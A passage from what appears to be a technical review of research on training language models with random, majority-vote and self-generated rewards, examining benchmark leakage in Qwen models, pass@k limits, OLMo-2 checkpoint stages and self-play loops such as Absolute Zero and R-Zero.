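The researchers then looked for where recall begins in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Researchers often regard the feed-forward parts as the model's store of facts. Copying the trained model's internal signals into the untrained model, one layer at a time, carried over much of the accuracy gain up to layer 20, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. Copying signals from the feed-forward parts carried over more of the gain than copying them from the attention parts.

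Certain feed-forward weights also influenced the output most in layers 21 and 22. The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall and that later layers adapt to the signal.

To test this, they put the untrained model's feed-forward weights back into some layers of the trained model. They measured accuracy on questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, which they treat as leaked:

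| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Untrained, with trained layers 21–22 only | 80% | 32% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 to their untrained weights removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva Math. Accuracy barely changed on questions that the model had always answered correctly. But layers 18 to 22 can't produce the gain alone. Keeping the trained weights in only those layers gave 46% on Minerva Math, below the untrained model's 50%.

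In a second intervention, the researchers scaled the activity of ten feed-forward units in a layer up or down while the model was answering. At layer 18, scaling them down lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and scaling them up raised it by 4.4. The same scaling had no consistent effect on a clean benchmark. The researchers chose the units partly by whether they favoured tokens in the correct answer, so some benefit from scaling them up is unsurprising. A scan of all layers gave noisy results, with scores between 32.5% and 57.5%, and the highest score came from a layer outside the 18–20 range.

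A third test damps 50 units at layer 19, but only when a detector classifies a question as one the model has probably seen before. The detector triggered damping on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had changed from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong again. The ICML lay summary of *Spurious Rewards Paradox* cites mostly unchanged performance on fresh questions as a finding, but in this test the scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench could not have changed, because the detector never triggered damping there. The test does show that the detector can tell MATH-500 questions from new ones, and that about 15% of the newly correct answers depend on the damped units.

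Together, the interventions show that the trained model's extra success on these questions depends partly on layers 18 to 20, but not that those layers carry a memorized answer. The weakest part of the evidence is the researchers' definition of a leaked question. A question can change from wrong to right because the model finishes its answer or avoids a slip, and the untrained model already answered 78% of the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions correctly in the later test.

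The researchers call one of their example questions an obvious case of leakage. It asks for $a+b$, where $-4 < 2(x-1) < 8$ has the solution $a < x < b$. In the successful response, the model solves the inequality step by step and gets −1 + 5 = 4. In the failed response, it writes a program that doesn't add 1 to the upper bound and gets 3. The difference looks like an ordinary algebra mistake.

Results from other Qwen models are mixed. Restoring layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B cut accuracy on 38 such questions from 39.5% to 2.6%, a stronger effect than in the larger model. Copying signals layer by layer in Qwen3-8B produced no comparable pattern, although the model completes truncated questions and improves with incorrect rewards.

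### Gains that leaked questions cannot explain

The two studies also disagree about Minerva Math. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats it as contaminated because Qwen's accuracy on it rose sharply with spurious rewards. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 questions from 60% of the text, about the same as Llama. Either the truncation test misses some forms of leakage, such as training data that contains the same solutions with differently worded questions, or the gains on Minerva Math have another cause.

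Prompts also affect more than recall of leaked questions. Without the chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, averaged over 16 sampled answers, rose from 5.8% to 9.5% on LiveMathBench, whose questions the model could not have seen, and from 48.8% to 68.5% on MATH-500. The relative improvement was larger on LiveMathBench. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also reports small gains on LiveMathBench after training. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which the paper attributes to tidier answers and abilities the model already had.

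Contamination explains some of the evidence well, especially why random rewards raised AIME 2024 scores by 10 points but did little for AIME 2025. Gupta and Joshi consider the debate open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. They warn that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

However, leaked questions are unlikely to explain several of the gains. Entropy training on a single question improved a model that Gao and colleagues had pretrained on strictly decontaminated text. Random rewards improved R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose base model completes hardly any truncated test questions, although DeepSeek's own training examples could have included test questions.

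Mao and colleagues also trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which contain no question to remember. The model responded differently to the training depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. In their main experiments, some OLMo-2 checkpoints also improved on arithmetic problems that the researchers had generated themselves.

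## How much the gains depend on what pretraining left in the model

Besides leaked test questions, pretraining can leave a model with skill at a whole kind of problem, which the model uses unreliably until further training brings it out. If the gains from ungrounded rewards come mainly from this skill, they should appear only on kinds of problems that the starting model already solves some of the time.

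### Whether true answers take a model past its own limit

Even training with an answer key may do little more than bring out skill the model already has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared starting models with versions trained on true answers or unit tests. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with k up to 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and, by the paper's account, overtook them on every benchmark.

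In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500. The scores are in percent:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
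| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Accuracy on the held-out problems nearly tripled, but the share that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. The model began to reliably solve some problems that it used to solve only occasionally, and stopped solving others at all.

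Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 34.5% of MATH-500 at the first attempt and 96.2% within 256 attempts. Almost all the room for improvement therefore lay in making the model more reliable. This matters for the experiments with spurious rewards, because a reward can make a model somewhat more reliable without identifying right answers.

The loss of coverage is less uniform than Yue and colleagues state. When they compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH-500 than the starting model (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). In the GRPO run, losses on that benchmark appeared only with longer training.

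Lucky guesses could account for much of pass@k on AIME. A model that guessed uniformly among the thousand possible answers would get a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability $1-0.999^{1024} \approx 64\%$. Yue and colleagues therefore dropped 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions as guessable, and the pass@k curves changed little. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining questions. The base model had answered seven of these correctly, and for five of the six that they could judge, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

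Their standard for a sound solution was fairly generous. In one of the base model's solutions that they print as correct, about town residents who own various objects, the model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and the final answer of 73 is right. The method was correct, so the example still suggests that the model knew how to approach the problem, but the solution would have counted as a failure if the model had made only one of the errors.

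Programming gives a cleaner test, because a program that passes all its unit tests is almost never a lucky guess. In the part of LiveCodeBench for which Yue and colleagues list results, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems.

Pass@k can also rise, so the result isn't an artifact of the measure. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions written by its stronger R1 model, a method called distillation. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the new solutions. A Go program can start from nothing and keep finding better moves through reinforcement learning, but a language model explores by sampling from what pretraining made likely, and anything far from that is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

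Yue and colleagues may have trained too narrowly to show what reinforcement learning can do. At 128 questions per step, 450 steps went through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on those problems but by only 3.2 on the held-out ones, as one would expect from a small set used too often. Sampling 32 responses per question instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They leave open whether a model trained on a much larger scale would eventually surpass the base model.

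*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim in its title, for training that follows a curriculum, a planned order of tasks. The arithmetic experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization* gives some support to this claim, since correct rewards made a typical answer better than the best of 16 earlier attempts. But beating the best of 16 attempts is much easier than beating the best of 256. Mao and colleagues also object that no finite number of samples shows everything a model could learn to do.

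These results make the success of ungrounded rewards less surprising. If rewards based on true answers mostly make a model more reliable at what it can already do, another reward can work nearly as well whenever it favours the same responses. The comparison covers open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the limit may be different for the strongest systems of 2026, which developers train at a much larger scale.

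### Spurious rewards outside mathematics

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method*, tested whether a model's starting pass@k predicts where spurious rewards work. They say that a model with a high starting pass@k has strong "model–task alignment", meaning that it is already good at that kind of task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps, with DeepScaleR for mathematics and SynLogic for logic puzzles. They used a variant of GRPO that tries to skip questions on which all responses earn the same reward.

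The tests included MATH-500, more SynLogic puzzles and KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed not to depend on prior knowledge. Before training, both models had a high pass@k on two KOR-Bench categories, Operation and Counterfactual. The table gives percent accuracy before training and after training with each reward. The last column is for one-example training.

| Model and task | Starting pass@k | Before | True answers | Random | Incorrect labels | Majority vote | One question |
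|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | High | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 69.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen, Operation | High | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 56.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | High | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 16.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | Low | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | Low | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 37.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama, Operation | High | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 |
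| Llama, Counterfactual | High | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 88.8 |
| Llama, SynLogic | Low | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Rewards based on true answers improved scores in every case, including on SynLogic, where both models started with almost no ability. The other methods mostly helped where the starting pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, was high. Accuracy on a single attempt was a poor predictor of gains. For example, random rewards lowered Llama's score on MATH-500, which started at 32.5%, but nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation, which started at 27.2%.

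Leaked questions can't easily explain the Operation gains, because neither model ever completed an Operation question word for word when given the first 80% of it. A habit of writing code can't explain Llama's gains there either, because Llama wrote no code in its Operation responses before or after training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards can work without contamination.

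On tasks with a low starting pass@k, the gains depended on the rare correct responses. Wu and colleagues updated the model only on correct responses in one training run and only on incorrect ones in another. Qwen's SynLogic score rose to 24.8% with the correct responses and stayed at 1.5% with the incorrect ones. When a model almost never gives the correct response, only an outside check can identify it.

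The pattern has exceptions. Incorrect labels and majority votes should have helped on Counterfactual but lowered both models' scores, although Llama had little room to improve there. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points when they should have failed. On MATH-500, majority voting raised Llama's score by 5.2 points, nearly as much as the 6.1 from true answers. Because only two models were tested, these exceptions somewhat weaken the evidence for the pattern.

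The Qwen gains on MATH-500 also start from a low baseline of 40.8%, which is about what the untrained model scores with the official chat template. *Reasoning or Memorization* reports 67.6% for the same untrained model without the template, which is higher than the scores after training with random rewards, with incorrect labels or on one question.

In their one-question training, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a puzzle that asks for the missing digits of an equation. The model never solved it in 300 steps, so the rewards never differed and the weights should not have moved. They report that the model's entropy and response length hardly changed. Yet its Operation score was 42 points higher after this training than before. Something other than training, perhaps the prompt, must have differed between the two measurements. The same difference could inflate Qwen's other gains on Operation.

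Their run of test-time reinforcement learning is more reliable evidence because they tracked the majority answer over 16 attempts throughout a single run. In 30 steps, the accuracy of that answer on Operation rose from 46.0% to 60.0% for Qwen and from 73.6% to 88.4% for Llama. On SynLogic, it rose from 2.2% to 5.2% for Qwen and from 1.5% to 2.2% for Llama. The link between existing skill and gains therefore holds up for majority voting outside mathematics and without leaked questions. It is plausible but less certain for random rewards.

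### Random rewards on successive checkpoints of one model

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides their pretraining, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Mao and colleagues instead compared checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2, which has the same size and design throughout training. Its developers released checkpoints from the whole training run. The main pretraining covers 3,896 billion tokens, mostly of web text, and mid-training adds another 50 billion.

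They trained each of 25 pretraining checkpoints and 12 mid-training checkpoints with GRPO for 500 updates, four times with rewards based on true answers and eight times with rewards based on coin flips. The task was arithmetic word problems generated by a program from templates, with 800 for training and 200 for testing. Each update used four responses to one question. The table gives accuracy in percent and average gains in points. The averages for the second, third and last rows, and for true answers in the fifth, come from the published scores of the individual runs.

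| Tokens seen | Before | True answers, average gain | True answers, best run | Random, average gain | Random, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.5 | +0.4 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | +1.8 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | +27.6 | 55.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 3,896 billion (end of pretraining) | 2.5 | +79.5 | 90.5 | +4.3 | 13.0 |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5 | +85.9 | 100.0 | +26.8 | 77.5 |
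| 50 billion into mid-training | 20.5 | +78.9 | 100.0 | −6.7 | 23.5 |

Mao and colleagues divide this history into three stages. Early on the model is "dormant", and neither rewards based on true answers nor random rewards help. Later it is "receptive", and true answers help a great deal while random rewards hardly help. In mid-training it becomes "autodidactic", or self-taught, and some runs with random rewards reach high accuracy.

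The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens had the same accuracy before training, yet the best run with true answers reached 8.5% from the first and 55.0% from the second. The extra pretraining had changed the model in a way that its initial accuracy didn't reflect.

The mid-training data included the GSM8K training problems and other material in the same style, so the model had just practised the kind of problem on which random rewards then helped. This suggests that by the third stage it was already familiar with the procedures for solving the test questions, though the questions themselves were new.

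The stages came in a similar order on other tasks, but at different times. At 462 billion tokens, OLMo-2 could hardly improve at arithmetic, but training with true answers already took it to 97.5% on questions that require looking up and combining invented facts. On programming problems, random rewards had no clear effect before mid-training, and models trained with them then reached at most 19.0%. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, never reached the third stage, while OLMo-3 reached it late in mid-training, when four of eight runs with random rewards gained more than ten points.

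The scores at these stages depend a good deal on how the researchers extract answers from the responses. At the end of pretraining, the model often answered the question and then invented another one, and the scoring program could take its number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the first answer, the starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. From that higher starting score, the average gain from true answers would be about 40 points instead of 79.5, if the trained models' scores stayed the same. About half of the "receptive" model's gain may therefore have come from learning to stop after answering.

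The high scores from random rewards also depend on lenient scoring. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 15 ended at or above 50%. When answers count only if they appear on the separate line the prompt asked for, all 15 fall below 50% and 11 score zero. Many of the rejected answers are numerically right, so this stricter scoring understates the model's arithmetic, but it does show that these runs did not teach the model to follow the requested format.

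### What reachability measures

Mao and colleagues interpret the stages as changes in reachability. For a starting model $\theta_0$, a training budget $B$ and a set $\mathfrak{A}$ of allowed procedures, they define it as

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0;U)$ is the model that procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces, $U$ stands for the random draws made during training, and $J$ is the score. The expectation averages over the random draws, and the supremum picks the best procedure. Random-reward training is one procedure that uses no answer key, so its average gain is a lower bound on the best average gain any such procedure could achieve. It can therefore help measure what pretraining left in the model. Researchers usually test this by training a small classifier on the model's internal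 signals with labelled examples, but then they can't be sure whether the answers came from the model or from what the classifier learned. Random rewards avoid this problem because they supply no labels.

Their theorem makes that precise with two statements. Let $R_t$ be the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ the correctness of the response, $X_t$ the question and $H_t$ the history of training so far. If a coin sets the reward independently of everything else, then

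$$I(R_t;\,C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

so knowing the reward tells nothing about whether the response was right. The other statement is the invariance result from the first section, that swapping the answer key for another leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged.

Majority-vote and entropy rewards also satisfy the invariance, since they don't use the answer key. But they don't satisfy the equation above, because agreement and confidence tend to correlate with correctness. The theorem therefore distinguishes a method that uses no labels from one whose reward carries no information about correctness. It doesn't limit how much either can improve a model.

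### The same responses, two different models

The stages could arise simply because later checkpoints write better responses, which would give random rewards better material to reinforce. To test this, Mao and colleagues took the last checkpoint of pretraining and the first of mid-training, and had each write 32,000 responses to the training questions. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses with the same coin flips, in 16 repetitions. The table gives accuracy before training and the average after it, with the two ways of scoring:

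| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Main scoring | Ignoring invented questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 → 3.1 | 41.5 → 28.8 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 → 18.0 | 14.5 → 38.4 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 → 5.4 | 41.5 → 21.2 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 → 27.2 | 14.5 → 39.3 |

The two models changed differently, so neither response quality nor the reward-misalignment model can be the whole explanation. These runs also used no clipping, which is another sign that gains from random rewards don't depend on it.

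The difference between the two models depends on the scoring. With the main scoring, the mid-training model gained more on average and its scores varied more. When the scorer ignored invented questions, random rewards made the pretraining model clearly worse and the mid-training model clearly better. Even then, the mid-training model only came close to the pretraining model's starting score.

The statistical support is weaker than the averages suggest. Mao and colleagues planned six comparisons in advance, all using the main scoring, and only one was significant after correction for multiple tests. On the responses from the end of pretraining, the mid-training model's score moved further from its starting point, in either direction. The tests did not establish that it improved more often.

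### Random tokens in place of questions

Mao and colleagues also tested how much the training questions contribute. They trained the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5%, with random rewards on five kinds of input. Four kept an instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The fifth consisted entirely of random tokens. They always tested on real arithmetic questions.

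| Training input | Runs | Average final score | Best final score | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic questions | 32 | 14.0 | 78.0 | 3 | 15 |
| The same questions with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6 | 55.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated general-knowledge questions | 16 | 23.3 | 86.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens after the instruction | 32 | 17.5 | 68.5 | 4 | 8 |
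| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

Real arithmetic questions worked no better than random tokens, as long as the prompt included the instruction. Without the instruction, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every evaluation in all 32 runs. Mao and colleagues infer that the prompt brings out a way of working that the random updates then change. With the instruction, the model writes something like a solution even when there is no problem to solve, so the updates act on the habits it uses for arithmetic.

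The instruction mostly widened the spread of scores. Half of the 32 runs with the instruction moved more than ten points up or down, compared with none of the 32 without it, a highly significant difference. The difference in gains, four with the instruction and none without it, is not significant ($p = 0.125$), and the average score with the instruction fell below the starting score. The two sets of random tokens also differed slightly, because the researchers removed digits and words such as "math" from the set without the instruction.

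Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly, starting at about 44% and ending anywhere from 0% to 91.5% with the instruction, but between 43% and 51% without it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that even among prompts with real questions, random rewards helped Qwen only with a narrow set. According to Mao and colleagues' summary of the paper, training Qwen2.5-Math on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, improved its MATH results little and lowered its AMC results.

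A short calculation shows why random updates can change average behaviour and why the prompt matters. Let $f$ be a smooth measure of behaviour, such as the probability of a right answer, $\hat g$ the random update and $\eta$ its size. The average update is zero, so the first effect on the average of $f$ comes from its curvature:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta + \eta \hat g) - f(\theta)\big] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\, C(\theta)\big)$$

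The matrix $C$ describes the directions in which the random updates vary. It depends on the model's responses to the training prompts, so different prompts push the model in different directions. The matrix $\nabla^2 f$ describes how $f$ curves in those directions.

If a model gives the right answer with probability 10%, and random updates raise or lower that answer's log-odds by 1 with equal chance, the probability becomes 23.2% or 3.9%, which averages 13.6%. If the probability starts at 90%, the same updates lower the average to 86.4%. Random updates therefore raise average accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong and lower it on questions the model usually gets right. This small effect could produce a modest average gain when accuracy starts low. It can't explain the runs that end near 80%, which are lucky outcomes from a wide spread of results.

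### Choosing the best run

Averaged over all 96 mid-training runs, random rewards gained 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points at the end of pretraining. Only 40 of the 96 runs ended above the starting score. Average gains per checkpoint ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and Mao and colleagues illustrate the third stage with the checkpoint that had the largest. But mid-training clearly raised the chance of a very good run. With random rewards, 15 of the 96 mid-training runs ended at or above 50%, compared with none of the 200 pretraining runs.

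Mao and colleagues plot the best run at each checkpoint, and this makes the third stage look much more solid than it is. If every run had a 15-in-96 chance of ending at 50% or more, at least one of eight would do so with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{81}{96}\right)^{8} \approx 74\%$$

so a curve of the best of eight would show a success at about three checkpoints in four, although five runs in six fail. In the data, it shows one at seven of the twelve. Runs with true answers had only four tries per checkpoint, so the two curves of best results aren't comparable either. The definition of reachability uses the average over random draws, and the best of eight runs doesn't estimate it.

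Someone who wanted a better model could still use the answer key to pick the best of several runs. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of $N$ finished runs adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information about the key, which is three bits for eight runs. Those three bits can make a large difference. At the first mid-training checkpoint, keeping the best of eight runs raises the score from an average of 40.3% to 77.5%. Random training followed by this choice is a search that uses the labels to select among models varied by random rewards.

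Deciding when to stop needs labels for the same reason. Random rewards could undo a gain as easily as produce one. Of the 96 mid-training runs with random rewards, 35 reached 50% at a scheduled evaluation, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end. In a smaller experiment, Mao and colleagues used true answers for the first 50 updates and coin flips for the next 450. Two of the five runs reached 78.5% and 90.5% by the hundredth update but finished at 1.0% and 3.0%.

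Although no individual run with random rewards used labels, labels also helped determine the training settings. Mao and colleagues chose the learning rate and one other setting after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, which they judged by accuracy. Their theorem takes these settings as given.

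## Self-play loops with and without an outside check

Most of the methods covered so far trained on questions that people had written, even when they used no answers. In a self-play loop, the model also writes the questions, so they come without an answer key and the loop needs another way to decide which responses to reward. It can run a program, take a majority vote among the model's own answers, or run tests that the model wrote. These options differ in how often they reward a wrong response, and in whether the mistakes cancel out or build up over training.

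### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model both to write programming puzzles and to solve them. A puzzle consists of a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns for it. One round works as follows:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a new program with an input.
2. Python runs the program. The puzzle survives only if the program returns something without an error, avoids a list of banned packages and gives the same output twice.
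3. That output becomes the answer. The model then attempts three types of puzzle: predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. Python checks each attempt. Any input that produces the right output counts, and a program must also work on pairs that the model has not seen. A right attempt earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1.
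5. The model also earns a reward for writing the puzzle, equal to the solver's failure rate. The reward is 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. One update then trains the model on both roles.

The loop started from a single puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged. People supplied the interpreter, the three puzzle types, the prompts, the banned list and the reward rules, but no other questions and no answers. The external grounding comes from running the code, which is very reliable because the right answer is by definition whatever the program returns. A few errors can still get through. For example, a program that gives a different output in one run out of ten would pass the two-run check 82% of the time.

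The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The models never trained on a mathematics problem, yet the Qwen models gained far more in mathematics than in programming. The researchers see this as general reasoning ability that transfers between subjects. It also looks like elicitation, since Qwen2.5-7B finished almost level with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model, which scores 56.3% in programming and 37.0% in mathematics. Other groups had trained 7B Qwen models on human-written mathematics problems with answer keys, and the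 best of those reached 45.8% in mathematics. Averaged over both subjects, however, the trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B beat the best of these models by 1.8 points.

### R-Zero: the solver votes on the answers

An interpreter can't run a word problem, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's majority answer instead. It starts with two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them.

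1. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the frozen Solver answers each one ten times. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers agrees with the most common one, the Challenger earns $1 - 2\,|\hat p - \tfrac12|$, less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree.
2. After five such updates, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The Solver again answers each ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label.
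3. A filter keeps the questions on which the most common answer got between three and seven of the ten votes.
4. The Solver trains on these for 15 steps with GRPO and earns 1 for each response that matches the label. The next round then starts with the improved Solver.

People supplied the thresholds, the program that reads the answers, and the prompts, including an instruction to write original competition problems. Nothing outside the model checks an answer during training.

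Huang and colleagues ran three rounds on four base models, including two OctoThinker models, which other researchers had built by continuing the pretraining of Llama models. They also tested Absolute Zero on the same models. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Starting model | Before | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
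| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on all four models, although its reward is less reliable. R-Zero practised on mathematics, which was also the subject of the tests, while Absolute Zero practised on code, so the result doesn't show that votes are as good as an interpreter. The gains were much smaller on the OctoThinker models than on the Qwen models, and Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 10.3% to 9.6% on AIME 2025.

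R-Zero also reports a run of ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, using 12,000 human-written problems with true answers. That run averaged 50.6%, only 0.7 points above R-Zero's self-play run, so true answers helped very little more than the model's own votes in this setup. The votes may be good enough, or most of the gain may not depend on which responses earn the reward, as with random rewards on some Qwen models. A random-reward control could separate these explanations, but the paper's ablations only switch off the filter and the repetition penalty.

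### How R-Zero's labels got worse

Checking the labels requires correct answers to questions that nobody has seen before, so Huang and colleagues had stronger models supply them. In one check, GPT-4o answered 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. In another, Gemini answered 500. They also tried a version in which a single model plays both roles. All results are for Qwen3-4B-Base, in percent:

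| Round | Labels right, by GPT-4o | Labels right, by Gemini | Test average | Labels right, one model in both roles | Test average, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | 46.5 | 33.8 | 43.9 |

Both checks show the labels getting worse in every round. Their accuracy estimates differ by 14 points in round three, more than sampling error would explain, so the true accuracy is uncertain. The labels probably got worse because the questions became harder. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the Solver from round one got 59% of the first round's questions right and 47% of the third round's.

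The first round raised the average from 42.6% by about 5.5 points, the next two together added about one more, and the fourth lowered it by 2.6. Finding the best round required labelled tests, so even this loop used external grounding to decide when to stop.

The decline began later in the larger model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and the 4-billion model after three, even though their labels were almost equally accurate in the first round, at 70.6% and 71.0%. The larger model was still improving when fewer than half its labels were right. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels can't be the only cause of the decline. They suspect that a model trained only on its own text loses variety and amplifies its own biases.

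The decline came after 45 steps, far sooner than in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote runs, which lasted for hundreds of steps. R-Zero's filter may be part of the reason, because it removes questions with high agreement among answers, which kept Shafayat and colleagues' training stable. But R-Zero scored about two points lower in mathematics without the filter, probably because the filter also removes badly posed questions on which hardly any answers agree.

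### Tests that the model writes

In a third design, the source of the reward depends on the task. The model receives a one-paragraph prompt about a topic, writes a problem and tries to solve it. In arithmetic and algebra, the reward comes from majority votes. In programming, the model writes five test cases with each problem, and the loop runs the solver's program on them.

Developers tried this on small instruction-tuned models. With rewards based on votes, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A reward for correct formatting alone gained much less. With rewards based on self-written tests, accuracy on Codeforces programming problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and from 23.1% to 38.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These figures average the best test scores that three runs reached within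 100 steps, so choosing the stopping point required an answer key. The developers also revised the prompts by hand until the model produced usable problems and tests.

Running self-written tests provides much less grounding than the check in Absolute Zero, where the model writes the program and Python computes the output. With self-written tests, the model also writes the expected output, so running them only checks whether the solver's program agrees with the model's prediction. If the model gets each expected output right 90% of the time, independently, a correct program passes all five tests only 59% of the time. Models are often less accurate than that. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi review, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair a faulty test suite were themselves defective and rejected the reference solution.

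Other loops are designed to make such checks more reliable. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent that uses software tools writes each task together with an example solution, some failed attempts and a function that verifies the result. The loop can then discard a task if its function rejects the example solution or accepts a failed attempt. This doesn't catch a mistake that the function and the examples share.

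*Propose, Solve, Verify* goes further and rewards programs only when a formal verifier proves that they meet a specification. The paper describes unit-test rewards as brittle and prone to spreading errors, and reports better accuracy on three benchmarks. However, a verified program can still solve the wrong problem if its specification does not express the intended one. Gupta and Joshi make this point about Lean, a widely used proof checker that certifies only the formal statement it receives.

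### How much a noisy reward slows learning

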